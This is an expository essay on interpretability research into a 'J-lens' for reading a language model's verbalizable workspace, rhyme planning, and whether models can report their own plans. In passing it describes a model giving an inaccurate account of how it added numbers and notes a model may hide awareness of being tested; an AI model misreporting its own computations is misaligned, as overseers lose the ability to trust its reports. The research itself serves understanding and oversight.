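Removing J-lens vectors did not neatly separate effortful tasks from automatic ones. Translation suffered badly, even though a bilingual person may translate a simple sentence without deliberation. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, some of which require real thought. The tasks it could still do mostly involve choosing between options or locating something in the text, and most of those it failed require it to produce something of its own. One reason may be that the researchers protected only the most likely next tokens, so the removal could also have taken out words the model was preparing for later. Gurnee and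 colleagues suggest defining a language model's automatic processing as whatever it can do without the J-space. But that would make it true by definition that automatic processing doesn't need the J-space, so we could no longer count this as a discovery.

### Does the method build in its result?

A sceptic could object that the J-lens selects states that can affect what a model says, so it should be no surprise that they do. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a similar worry about the network's connections. A method that looks for influential vectors will find vectors with unusually large effects, even if each works through a different mechanism.

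The objection is strongest against the simple demonstrations of report, where Gurnee and colleagues themselves expected some connection by construction. It is weaker against the experiments on reasoning. The vector for "ant" was chosen because it makes the model more likely to say "ant", and nothing in the formula requires it to make the model answer "6" to a question about legs. The objection also fits poorly with the results from the Spanish passages. If J-lens vectors merely had strong effects in general, swapping them should have disturbed the continuation as well as the answers, but the continuation was unaffected. The splitting tests weaken the objection too, because they started from vectors that the researchers had made without the J-lens.

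These replies don't answer one part of the charge. Gurnee and colleagues searched only for states associated with words, so their results can't show that a model can put everything it has available into words. They would count an available state as part of the remainder if it corresponded to no word or took more than one token to express. For example, the J-lens gives the idea of blackmail only as the fragment "black". They tried to fix this with an alternative lens for whole words. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer.

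The same gap limits what we can conclude about plans. If a planned word appears in the J-space and swapping it changes the model's answers to unrelated questions, we have good evidence that the plan is available. If the word doesn't appear there, the plan may still be available in a form the J-lens can't read.

### What happened on another model?

Nanda and two junior researchers had an early draft of the study and tried to reproduce it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another company. They built a J-lens from 25 passages instead of a thousand. This should have been enough, since Gurnee and colleagues got good results with only ten. Nanda concluded that he had replicated the core claims, but the detailed results are more mixed.

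In tests by Nanda's group, swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Telling the model to hold something in mind while it copied a sentence worked moderately well. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" had appeared in the J-lens. Instructions not to think about something are less reliable. Nanda's group also reproduced a result about translation between internal and written languages. In the original experiment, Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English word "big" appeared in its J-space before it answered in Chinese, and swapping "big" for "long" changed the Chinese answer to match.

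The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. The experiments on two-step questions seemed to work weakly at first, but when the group swapped the answer instead of the middle step, the effect was always at least as large. Nanda had an alternative explanation for such cases. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at "Paris" in one step, without first working out "France". Swapping "France" would then change the answer because "France" and "Paris" share this Frenchness, even though the model hadn't reasoned from one to the other.

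Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude, where swapping the middle step was more effective than swapping the answer in the relevant layers. He thinks it may well be right for Qwen, because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two steps. The replication therefore supports the claim that the J-lens can find states with real effects in another company's model, but it gives much less support to the claim that models in general use those states for multi-step reasoning. The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments on Claude.

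Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a kind of working memory, partly for a reason that doesn't depend on these experiments. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which ones will be needed. Many names might retrieve "basketball", and many later computations might use it, so it is efficient to store the concept in the same form every time. He adds that if only one circuit uses a state, there is no reason to store it in the shared form. A rhyme used only to finish the current line might be such a state.

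He also warns that the J-lens is imprecise and will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. These errors are likely to matter more when researchers use it to change a model than when they only read from it. He is especially cautious about experiments that remove a word's vector and then judge the model by what it writes. A model that stops writing that it is being tested may still have the thought and only be unable to produce the word. This problem is even harder to avoid with a planned word, since removing the state should stop the model from writing the word in either case.

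### A set, a stream or a workspace?

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that are often conflated under the term "global workspace". The weakest is that a model has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report and reason with. A *privileged stream* would also be unified. New contents would have to compete with those already there, and shared mechanisms would control what gets in and what effects it has. A *workspace* in the full sense of Baars's theory would also connect specialised modules and send the same information to all of them.

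Gurnee and colleagues consider the evidence for a privileged set strong. They also see signs of a stream, such as one step in a calculation leading to the next and attention heads that carry J-space contents, but don't find them conclusive. The measurements of those heads are averages, so each head might carry only some of the contents, or carry them imperfectly. They also can't yet explain how information enters the J-space. As for the full workspace, they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rest of the network consists of separate modules.

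Butlin and colleagues also distinguish the J-space from the set of available contents that it may approximate, which they call the W-space. The J-space has separate vectors for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", where the W-space might have only one representation of a dog. The W-space might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, which the J-lens can't show. This matters for what a model could know about its plan, because we can't tell from a J-lens reading that contains "fight" whether the model represents it as the word that will end the line or as the subject of the poem.

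Having its plan in a privileged set of states may be enough for a model to know the plan in the demanding sense, even if the states enter the set in different ways. A unified stream would matter more for the claim that the model considers its plan and all its other current contents together.

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, calling the study a landmark, and they think the J-space meets their criterion of global availability. They also point out that the brain's workspace depends on loops, in which activity returns to earlier areas and sustains itself. A transformer has no such loops within a single step, but successive layers can serve some of the functions of a loop, as they do when Claude goes from 21 to 42 to 49. The model also takes each word it writes as input, though it has no activity without input or a continuing text.

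Their other reservation was about ignition, the sudden entry of information into the workspace. Their first draft said the study had not demonstrated it, and Gurnee and colleagues then added experiments. In one, they fed the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activity changed gradually with the proportions. From about layer 38, it settled on one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a certain proportion. When the blend was evenly balanced, the activity settled on different countries in different sentences, much as the brain's responses vary at the threshold.

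This striking parallel isn't specific to the J-space. The rest of the activation also settled on one country, only a little later and less sharply. Information outside the J-space can therefore be just as definite, and we can't tell from a sudden switch whether a state is available.

The study also tested whether tasks compete for space, as they should in a limited workspace. Claude could hold two unrelated ideas in mind while copying a sentence without much difficulty. When one of the tasks was arithmetic, the answer reached the top of the J-lens on 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only task. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity, but aren't sure that the limits resemble human ones. At their suggestion, Anthropic also began testing whether the J-space helps a model connect words across a gap. In the word lists it used, "river" always came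 last if "violin" came first. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

The J-space typically contains about 25 active J-lens vectors at once, but these are not 25 separate thoughts. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of an 80-word list appeared in the J-lens after the first few words, including animals Claude had not yet reached. Most of those words appeared because the model was representing the category, so a rhyme could appear in the J-lens merely because it fits the poem's subject.

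## Are plans for upcoming words among the available contents?

"Fight" suits a poem about a soldier, so a J-lens reading alone can't show that the model was planning to end the line on it. The swap that turned "coming fight" into "morning light" is better evidence, because it shows that a state in the J-space controlled both the rhyme and the word before it.

Other states guide the text without normally entering the J-space, such as the character count a model uses to determine when to break a line. Whether a plan is available may therefore depend on the kind of plan and the task in the prompt.

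### How much evidence comes from couplets?

The result with "fight" and "light" comes from a single couplet. Gurnee and colleagues ran their larger swap test on fifty factual questions. They include more verse in their appendices but report no other case in which swapping a rhyme changed the words before it.

One appendix compares the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, one of which consists of an unstated number of poems. At the line break, the J-lens found the expected word much more reliably than the logit lens, while the tuned lens found almost nothing. The researchers also removed the word's J-lens vector and measured how much the model's predictions changed at every position except the word's own. This doesn't show whether the new words led up to a different ending.

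A test of automated auditing used the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. An AI investigator judged four claims about how the model had planned the couplet. With J-lens readings from one layer, the investigator scored about as well as one using a method that describes activations in sentences. But the correct answers came from the sentence-based method, so the test shows only that the two methods agree.

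Nanda's group failed to reproduce the poetry result on Qwen, but Nanda still finds the soldier couplet persuasive because the model must have worked out which word would most naturally come before the ending. One clear case is enough to show that a planned rhyme can guide a line from within the J-space, but not how often this happens.

Even for this couplet, it is not entirely clear when the plan took effect. The researchers made the swap at every position, so the change could have depended on the state at the line break or on a later one. The only earlier word that changed was the one right before the rhyme. The result could have been the same if the model had selected its ending just after "Prepared to face the", much as Qwen-3 14B prepares for "night" by writing "in the".

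Swapping "fight" for a word like "battle", which fits the subject but doesn't rhyme with "night", would also help. If the state represents the ending, the line should still tend to end on "battle". If it represents only the subject, the line might mention a battle but end on a rhyme.

After the swap, the researchers looked only at how the model finished the line. The J-lens finds states that make a word more likely now or later, and a plan to write "fight" is such a state almost by definition. We can expect that other processes could use the plan too, as they could with "France", but the researchers didn't test this on a rhyme.

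### A plan the model never writes down

Because the model eventually writes the rhyme, a plan to end on "fight" is hard to distinguish from a tendency to say "fight". The choice between A and B avoids this problem because the model answered with a single letter and never wrote "repeat" or "switch". Swapping those words in the J-space still reversed its choice.

A tendency to say "switch" would not explain why the model chose the other letter. Some later part of the computation must have combined "switch" with the fact that the last choice was A. Compared with the couplet, this is stronger evidence that the model reasons from a state representing what it will do, but weaker evidence that it plans ahead, because the answer is one character long and no words lead up to it.

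The prompt also told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch. Without that instruction, it might have made the same choice by a more direct route, with neither word in the J-space. This is a single example, like the soldier couplet, although the researchers tested the swap in both directions.

### When does a plan become an output?

Gurnee and colleagues call the early layers, where the J-lens gives mostly noise, "sensory", and layers 38 to 92 the "workspace". They call the last few layers "motor" because these prepare the word the model is about to write. When Claude thought about citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the middle layers showed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly", while the last layers showed "edly", the piece needed to finish it.

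At the line break in the couplet, the next word is "Prepared", so "fight" in the middle layers can't be a word the model is about to output. After "coming", "fight" is the next word, and it may appear in the middle layers as well as in the last ones. There is no sharp border between workspace states and motor states. The J-lens gradually gets better at predicting the next token through the workspace layers, then improves steeply near the end. The researchers placed the boundary after looking at statistics like these, and they acknowledge that they have no principled definition of what separates the two.

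The upper workspace layers already seem to be partly involved in producing output. In one experiment, Claude read sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France", both when the question asked for the country and when it asked for a different one. The researchers interpret these late states as an intention to output a word.

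The layer at which a state forms also limits what can use it. An attention head reads earlier positions as they stand at its own layer, so a rhyme that forms at layer 50 of the line break can influence many layers at later positions, while one that forms at layer 90 can influence only the last few. The network's connections are consistent with this, since neurons read from the J-space most strongly in the early workspace layers and write to it most strongly in the later ones. A state's availability depends more on how many processes can still use it than on whether we call it workspace or motor.

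Classifying states by what they usually do can also hide plans. In a separate analysis, the researchers counted a feature as motor if the next token was among the ten words it promoted most on more than a tenth of its strongest activations. Suppose a feature for "rabbit" becomes active at the line break and then more strongly just before the model writes "rabbit". This rule could classify the feature as motor even though it had guided the whole line.

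### Plans that no single token can name

The J-lens could find "fight" because the word is a single token. A plan to end on "photosynthesis" would appear at best as the fragment "phot", and changing a fragment may not change the plan. When the researchers asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, they couldn't change the answer from "Russian" to "German" by swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", but they succeeded with vectors for the whole names Tchaikovsky and Beethoven.

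These whole-word vectors may be better at detecting a word the model is about to write than one it plans to write several words later, because the researchers made each vector by averaging the model's activity at the end of passages that led up to the word.

Some contents have no name short enough for the J-lens to show. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated "(4+17)*2+7", the J-lens showed "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70. Nothing similar appeared for adding seven, perhaps because no single token means "add seven". A plan to end on any word that rhymes with "night", or to finish with a joke, might be equally hard to detect.

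The model's vocabulary also limits what the J-lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's group found such phrases in the J-lens after lines of verse like "the drummer boy marched in line", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise the kind of text it was continuing, although these results are preliminary. Nanda suspects that other models form similar states but have no token that would reveal them. If so, the J-lens could miss a plan in one model that it would find in another.

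### Counting the characters in a line

We learn more about unavailable states from the character count, because numbers do have tokens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages divided into lines and set it three tasks. For each task, they also replaced any number from 40 to 49 in the J-space with the corresponding number from 60 to 69. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Before the swap | After the swap |
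|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | Breaks it at the same place |
| Say how many characters there are | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The researchers repeated this on eleven passages, and Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The count was almost never in the J-lens while Claude continued the text. It appeared moderately often when Claude was asked for the count, and most often when Claude was asked for the count's first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the position of the line break.

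The question about the first letter is especially useful because Claude never wrote the number, so it had to get from the count to the number's spelling internally. The state behind the count could therefore be used in at least one further step of reasoning.

The unchanged line break is weak evidence that Claude breaks lines without using the J-space, because the J-space contained no numbers and there was almost nothing to swap. The main evidence is that the numbers were absent, even though the J-lens readily shows them when a question requires them. The Spanish passages provide the missing test, since "Spanish" was in the J-space while Claude continued the text and swapping it still made no difference.

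Gurnee and colleagues compare the count to the visual information in blindsight. The comparison works when Claude is simply continuing text, but not when Claude is asked about the line length. That question brings the count into the J-space, whereas asking a patient what is in his blind area doesn't enable him to see it. The count is therefore recruitable, like the number of windows on the driver's sister's house.

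Recruitment is not always accurate. The researchers also told the model to silently count the characters in each line as it read. After a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty" along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43. In Claude Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top numbers matched the true width, depending on the wording of the instruction.

This count represents the length of the line so far, and the line break it helps produce is the next token, so it is not strictly a planning state. The count shows that a state can reliably guide what a model writes without being available, but we need another example to see whether this is also true of information about a later word.

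### What changes when someone asks?

Claude could supply the adjective that a passage called for, "unacceptable", without the word "adjective" entering the J-space. The label appeared there only when Claude was asked for the part of speech. This example concerns only the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with verb tense, dialect, register, tone and whether a coming clause was singular or plural. Claude's predictions always suited the passage, even when the J-lens readings contained little or no trace of the property's name. For instance, Claude continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". The study presents one passage for each property and reports only J-lens readings, so these examples show when a property's name appears but not what effect it has.

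Dehaene and Naccache describe the results for the adjective and the character count as the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime. That could mean that the original state changes or that the model makes a second one, and the evidence favours a second state. When the researchers removed the J-space component of a probe for verb tense, a real past-tense sentence still moved the probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. The model therefore represents tense outside the J-space, whether or not it also forms a label for it. Gurnee and colleagues say the J-space re-encodes such content in verbal form.

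They also cite earlier work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, who found that a model can represent the same fact about someone in different formats, depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person. The model could use only one of these formats to answer direct questions.

If a question creates a second state, that state can differ from the first. After the swap in the Spanish passages, Claude said that the language was French but continued in fluent Spanish. A model could similarly give the wrong answer about a planned word and still write that word, because its answer and its line would depend on different states.

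In the part-of-speech experiment, the question came before the passage, so Claude could form the label while reading. The experiment doesn't show that Claude could have answered an unexpected question after the passage. A question can make information available that would otherwise have guided only the writing, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the information was available before the question was asked.

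The definition of a planning state covers both cases because it doesn't require the state to be usable by anything besides the writing process. The state for "fight" was in the J-space, but another model might prepare a rhyme entirely outside it. The same model might even do both, planning outside the J-space when the prompt asks only for a poem and forming an available version of the plan when the prompt also asks how the poem will end.

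## Can a model report its plan, and where does the report come from?

Suppose we stop Claude while it is writing the couplet about the soldier, just after "Prepared to face the", and ask which word it plans to end the line on. It answers "fight". This is correct, because Claude ended the line on "fight" when it wasn't interrupted. But someone who had read only those ten words might well guess "fight" too, so we can't tell from the answer whether Claude consulted its plan.

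### A word in mind and a plan in mind

Even if the planning state did produce the answer, the model might not know that the word is its plan. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as replies to that question usually do, and the stimulation then makes it write "love". The sentence is true and the internal state caused it, but the model may not have registered that it was thinking about love until it wrote the word.

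Planned words are especially prone to this problem because a state for "fight" already makes the model more likely to write "fight". Lindsey therefore requires that a report come from a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love" rather than just "love". For a plan, the model would have to represent "fight" as the word that will end this line.

"Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (Lindsey, 2025) doesn't show directly that models represent their own internal states, but it looks for indirect signs by asking questions that an internal state alone can't answer. If the concept "love" is injected into a model's activity and the model says "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, that "yes" can't have come straight from the state for "love". Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about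 20% of the time, which is evidence of limited and unreliable introspection.

A model can also name a word it has available but be wrong about the word's role. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought. They implanted nothing, but began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected one. Claude's most likely next word was "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while Claude was reading the prompt. The researchers suspected that the answer came from that earlier state. If so, Claude correctly named a word it was already representing but mistook it for an implanted thought. It could similarly name "fight" and mistake it for the subject of the poem.

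The J-lens sometimes shows words for a mental activity as well as its content. While Claude copied a sentence and concentrated on citrus fruits, "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused" appeared at earlier layers than "orange". But the prompt had told Claude to concentrate on something, and the J-lens gives only a list of words, so we can't tell whether the model connected "imagine" with "orange". If a reading of the plan contained both "ending" and "fight", we likewise couldn't tell whether the model connected them.

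### Four routes to "fight"

The model could have answered by reading the planning state, with attention carrying the stored state for "fight" from the earlier positions to the question.

The model could also *compute the continuation afresh* when asked and give the line's last word. It would then answer "fight" even if it had no plan when we stopped it.

The model could *infer the word from the text*. "Fight" is a likely choice for any writer, given a soldier, a night march, something to be faced and the need for a rhyme.

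Finally, it could *repeat general knowledge about models*. Claude may have learned in training that language models choose their rhymes early and tend to pick obvious ones. It could then conclude from the first line alone that a model's couplet about a soldier and the night will end on "fight".

All four give the same answer, but only the first is a report of the plan in the full sense. Computing the continuation is harder to classify. If a planning state exists, the computation will normally use it, because attention can read the state just as it would if the model were still writing. A model that answers this way has used its plan, perhaps without representing it as a plan.

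### Describing a method of addition

A report that repeats general knowledge can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 through parallel pathways, but its explanation described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

The other routes offered little help, because the number 95 doesn't show how the model reached it, and doing the sum again would only give 95 again. But schoolbook explanations of addition are common in the text that models learn from. If the model had added by carrying, it would have given the same explanation, which would then have been true but no better grounded.

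The researchers caught the mistake because they had traced the calculation separately. The same kind of failure could easily go unnoticed with a planned rhyme, because general knowledge often gives the correct word.

### Introspection and outside observers

Comsa and Shanahan proposed a fairly modest criterion for introspection in 2025. As *Don't Ask* (2026) summarises it, a report must be causally connected to the state it describes, and language that merely sounds introspective is not enough. In their example, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

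The temperature helped cause that report, but it could have done so through the sentence. A high temperature produces odder sentences, and anyone who reads one can guess that the temperature was high. A plan can affect a report in the same indirect way. It helps select the words "Prepared to face the", and the model then infers "fight" from them. On a generous reading of the causal criterion, this would count as introspection, although anyone with the same text could infer the word equally well.

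Song and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model with *privileged access* to its own state should judge that state better than another model given the same prompt and text. They tested this with sentences that models had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. In some cases the model that wrote the sentence reflected on its own temperature, and in others the same model or a different one judged the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. Reflection was no more accurate, and the models' reports followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual temperature.

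This is a good reason to doubt the original example but a weak reason to doubt that models can report plans. The program applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the model has no direct access to the setting. A planning state, by contrast, is inside the model, where later computation can use it.

### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

The comparison with an observer goes back to an experiment by Binder and colleagues in 2024. They trained models to predict their own responses to a prompt without giving them, and each model predicted itself better than other models could. They acknowledged that a model might do this by silently computing its response and then extracting the detail it had been asked about. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call this a "very specific and limited kind of introspection".

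Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about their own behaviour and the same kind of claims about each other's. Training helped considerably, but a model trained on data about the other predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did itself. The models had learned from the data and showed no sign of using information about themselves that only they had.

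*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how often they would behave in certain ways with their measured behaviour. The correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only an abstract description of the behaviour. It rose to 0.19 when they saw a record of their own past behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same record.

Two other studies found that models explain themselves better than other models explain them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained several models to predict facts about a target model's inner workings, such as the effect of patching one of its activations. The target learned to do this more accurately than the other models, including more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its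 behaviour in other cases, and helps more than an explanation by a model from another family that gave the same answer. Models that reason in writing before they answer might benefit from access to that reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models had the advantage too, and they don't reason in writing first.

The two negative results concern general patterns of behaviour, while the positive ones concern a particular answer or computation, which is closer to a plan for one line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, lists intermediate plans among the things a model might store and be able to report, but this is still a hypothesis. A model may also explain itself well because it works through the problem again in the same way, without using the earlier state.

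A model may have access to its own states even when an observer outperforms it, because the observer may have better evidence. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tried to predict from models' internal activity when they would fail to come up with a word. The average failure rate of five other models on the same item was a better predictor than any probe of the model's own activity. A model that outperforms every observer, however, probably has some special route to the answer.

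### Reporting the factors behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues found a way to rule out two of the four routes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom chose between a different kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each respect a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and +100. If $o_i$ is an option's standardised score for respect $i$, the character always prefers the option with the higher total:

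$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

The models were given 50 choices by each character, but never the weights. The researchers then used a fresh set of choices to work out which weights the models were using. Those weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model.

In new conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without letting them make a choice first. The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models were using. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment.

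The models couldn't infer the weights from the conversation, because it contained no choices. General knowledge helped little, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers asked the original models, before this training, the same questions, and their reports had almost no correlation with the weights (0.10 and −0.01).

The models could still have imagined making some choices and summarised the results. Training could also have changed their choices and their descriptions together, without either depending on the other. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. The weights also differ from a plan because they are lasting dispositions learned from thousands of examples, whereas the state for "fight" forms during one couplet. A model might be able to report one but not the other.

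### States that don't reach the report

Injecting a state into a model doesn't guarantee that the model can report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states for pain, sadness and fear into models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models almost never named the emotion in trials where a comparison report, based only on the text, failed to name it. Under one set of conditions, Llama named the emotion in 4 of 120 trials, but the text-only report named it in 3 of the same trials, so the injected state added almost nothing.

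A model's probabilities can also contain information that its written answer leaves out. *Knowing Without Naming* found that when a model was asked whether it would know a word, the probability it gave to "Yes" predicted its later success better than chance. Its written rating was not a reliable guide. In a test of planned words, it would therefore be sensible to check the probability of "fight" as well as the word the model gives.

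Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found one way that information can be present and usable in a model but unavailable for answering direct questions. Suppose a model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." While it processes the words about Bob, its vectors represent his trait in one format, which the paper calls the *current-entity slot*, and Alice's in another, the *prior-entity slot*.

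To find the slots, they gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each described in four sentences that implied a trait. They trained a probe that could learn several formats and choose between them at each position. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's very well, using almost unrelated directions for the two (correlation 0.11).

The model uses the prior-entity slot to work out who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. But when asked "Is anyone tall?", it reads Alice's trait from the current-entity slot at the words about her. It doesn't use the copy stored with Bob, although a probe can read the answer from that copy.

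This limitation is usually harmless because there are two copies, but it causes problems when a sentence attaches two facts to one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". The open-weight models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested performed close to chance on questions about such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them.

A model could store a planned rhyme in a format that attention can use when writing the line but not when answering questions about it. The model would then fail to report the word even though its planning state represented it clearly. Newer models might succeed because they have a connection that older ones lack, so one model's failure is weak evidence about the next.

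### Keeping a secret word

In a guessing game such as twenty questions, one player thinks of a word and answers questions about it before revealing it. A model could play this part without choosing a word in advance, by keeping its answers consistent and finding a word at the end that fits them all. A consistent game therefore doesn't by itself show that the model remembered a word that had not yet appeared in the conversation.

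The experiment in which Claude silently chose a sport doesn't show which of these happens. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, so Claude may have settled on soccer only when it had to name a sport. A better test would swap the word only at positions before the first question, then check whether the later answers and the final reveal all fit the new word.

In a related experiment on remembered intentions, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the conversation but injected a vector for "bread" at positions before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so Claude's judgement must have depended on its earlier internal states.

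This is close to remembering a plan, but Claude may not have represented "bread" as a word it was going to write. The injected vector represented bread in general. If that was enough to make Claude say it had intended the word, Claude may only be checking whether the word matches a concept that was already active. If so, it would also say it had planned a word whose concept was active for some other reason.

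### Interrupting a couplet

A more decisive test would ask the model to report a real plan. Researchers would stop the soldier couplet after "Prepared to face the", when both "coming fight" and "morning light" are still possible, and replace "fight" with "light" in the planning state. In one run, they would let the model finish the line. In another, they would end the model's turn and ask which word it was going to end the line with. If the model is reporting its plan, both the line's last word and the answer should change to "light".

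The researchers have to stop the swap before they ask the question. If they continued it while the model was writing its answer, they would be editing the answer directly, as in the sports experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have already shown that researchers can alter a model's stored states without changing the text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies a similar safeguard. In that study, the researchers disturb a model's internal activity. Before the model has written anything that might reveal the answer, they ask it whether and where they did so.

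A different model would serve as the observer and predict the ending from the same words. The swap doesn't change those words, so it can't affect the observer's prediction. The observer would mainly show how predictable the couplets are. If it also predicts "fight" nearly every time, the model's correct answers without a swap are very weak evidence that it can report its plan. A second copy of the same model would be a poor observer because it would form the same planning state when it read the text.

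The line and the report could still change together because the model computed the continuation afresh from the altered state. To distinguish this from reading the original plan, the researchers could add two words of their own after the swap, making the line "Prepared to face the foe and", then ask which word the model had been heading for before the addition. The table shows the answer each route should give.

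| Route to the answer | No swap | "Fight" swapped for "light" | Swap, then "foe and" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the planning state | fight | light | light |
| Computing the continuation afresh | fight | light | fight |
| Inferring the word from the text | fight | fight | fight |
| Repeating general knowledge | fight | fight | fight |

In the last column, the grammar now calls for "fight", so the answer "light" would have to depend on the earlier plan.

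One more question would test whether the model knows that the word is its plan. Before the couplet, the user mentions that her favourite word is "light". Partway through the second line, she asks whether the line will end on her favourite word. The model should say no without the swap and yes after it, and a state for "light" can't produce either answer just by making the model more likely to say "light". The researchers should also try adding a weaker state for "light" that brings a lantern into the line but leaves "fight" at the end. A model that knows which word it is planning should still say no, while one that relies on the kind of matching suspected in the "bread" experiment would say yes.

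Existing experiments contain parts of this test. In the soldier couplet, the model wrote a line but wasn't asked about its plan. The sports experiment included a question but no line. The line and the report may not change together, since only the answers changed in the Spanish passages. If only the line changed in the couplet test, the plan would be guiding the writing without affecting the report. If only the report changed, the model would be describing a state that didn't control the line.

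Asking about the plan may make it available, as happened with the character count. Researchers could measure how much a warning helps the model report its plan by announcing the question before some couplets and not others. If the report matches the swapped-in plan only after a warning, the plan is recruitable rather than ready for use. Each couplet would need a new conversation, since an earlier interruption would also serve as a warning.

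## Can a model object to its plan and correct it?

A speaker who knows how her sentence will end can usually stop before she finishes it. Halfway through a wedding toast, she may realise that her joke will embarrass the groom and end the sentence another way. If she says the wrong name, she notices because it isn't the name she meant to say. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this a mistake in performance, since the fault lies in what the speaker did, not in what she intended. The speaker can then repeat the sentence with the right name, or change her plan and turn the slip into a joke.

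A model that can report its plan may not be able to object to it or correct it. It might answer "fight" when asked how its line will end, yet be unable to end the line any other way. It might also detect that the line is going wrong and carry on regardless. Because a model can't delete a token it has written, it has to drop a planned word before writing it or add a correction afterwards.

### Keeping a thought out of mind

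Claude can hold something in mind on request, as it did with citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting. It can also calculate this way. When researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though Claude wrote neither number.

Much of this apparent control is priming. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares several ways of bringing up a concept. The concept almost never reached the top of the J-lens when the prompt didn't mention it. Telling the model to concentrate on it often put it there, and more often in larger models. But merely naming the concept somewhere in the prompt worked nearly as well.

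Telling models "do not think about" a concept made it appear about as often as merely mentioning it did. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear. When the prompt described the concept as irrelevant to the task, the concept appeared much less often than after a mere mention, but it did not disappear entirely.

A request not to end a line with "light" may therefore bring "light" into the J-space. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a model may have to represent the forbidden word to avoid it.

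### Avoiding a word

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with hints such as the sentence about croissants and the Louvre. They asked Claude to name either the implied country or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which Claude did both reliably, meaning it gave the implied word a probability of at least 85% when asked for it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it. Then they removed the J-lens vector for the implied word.

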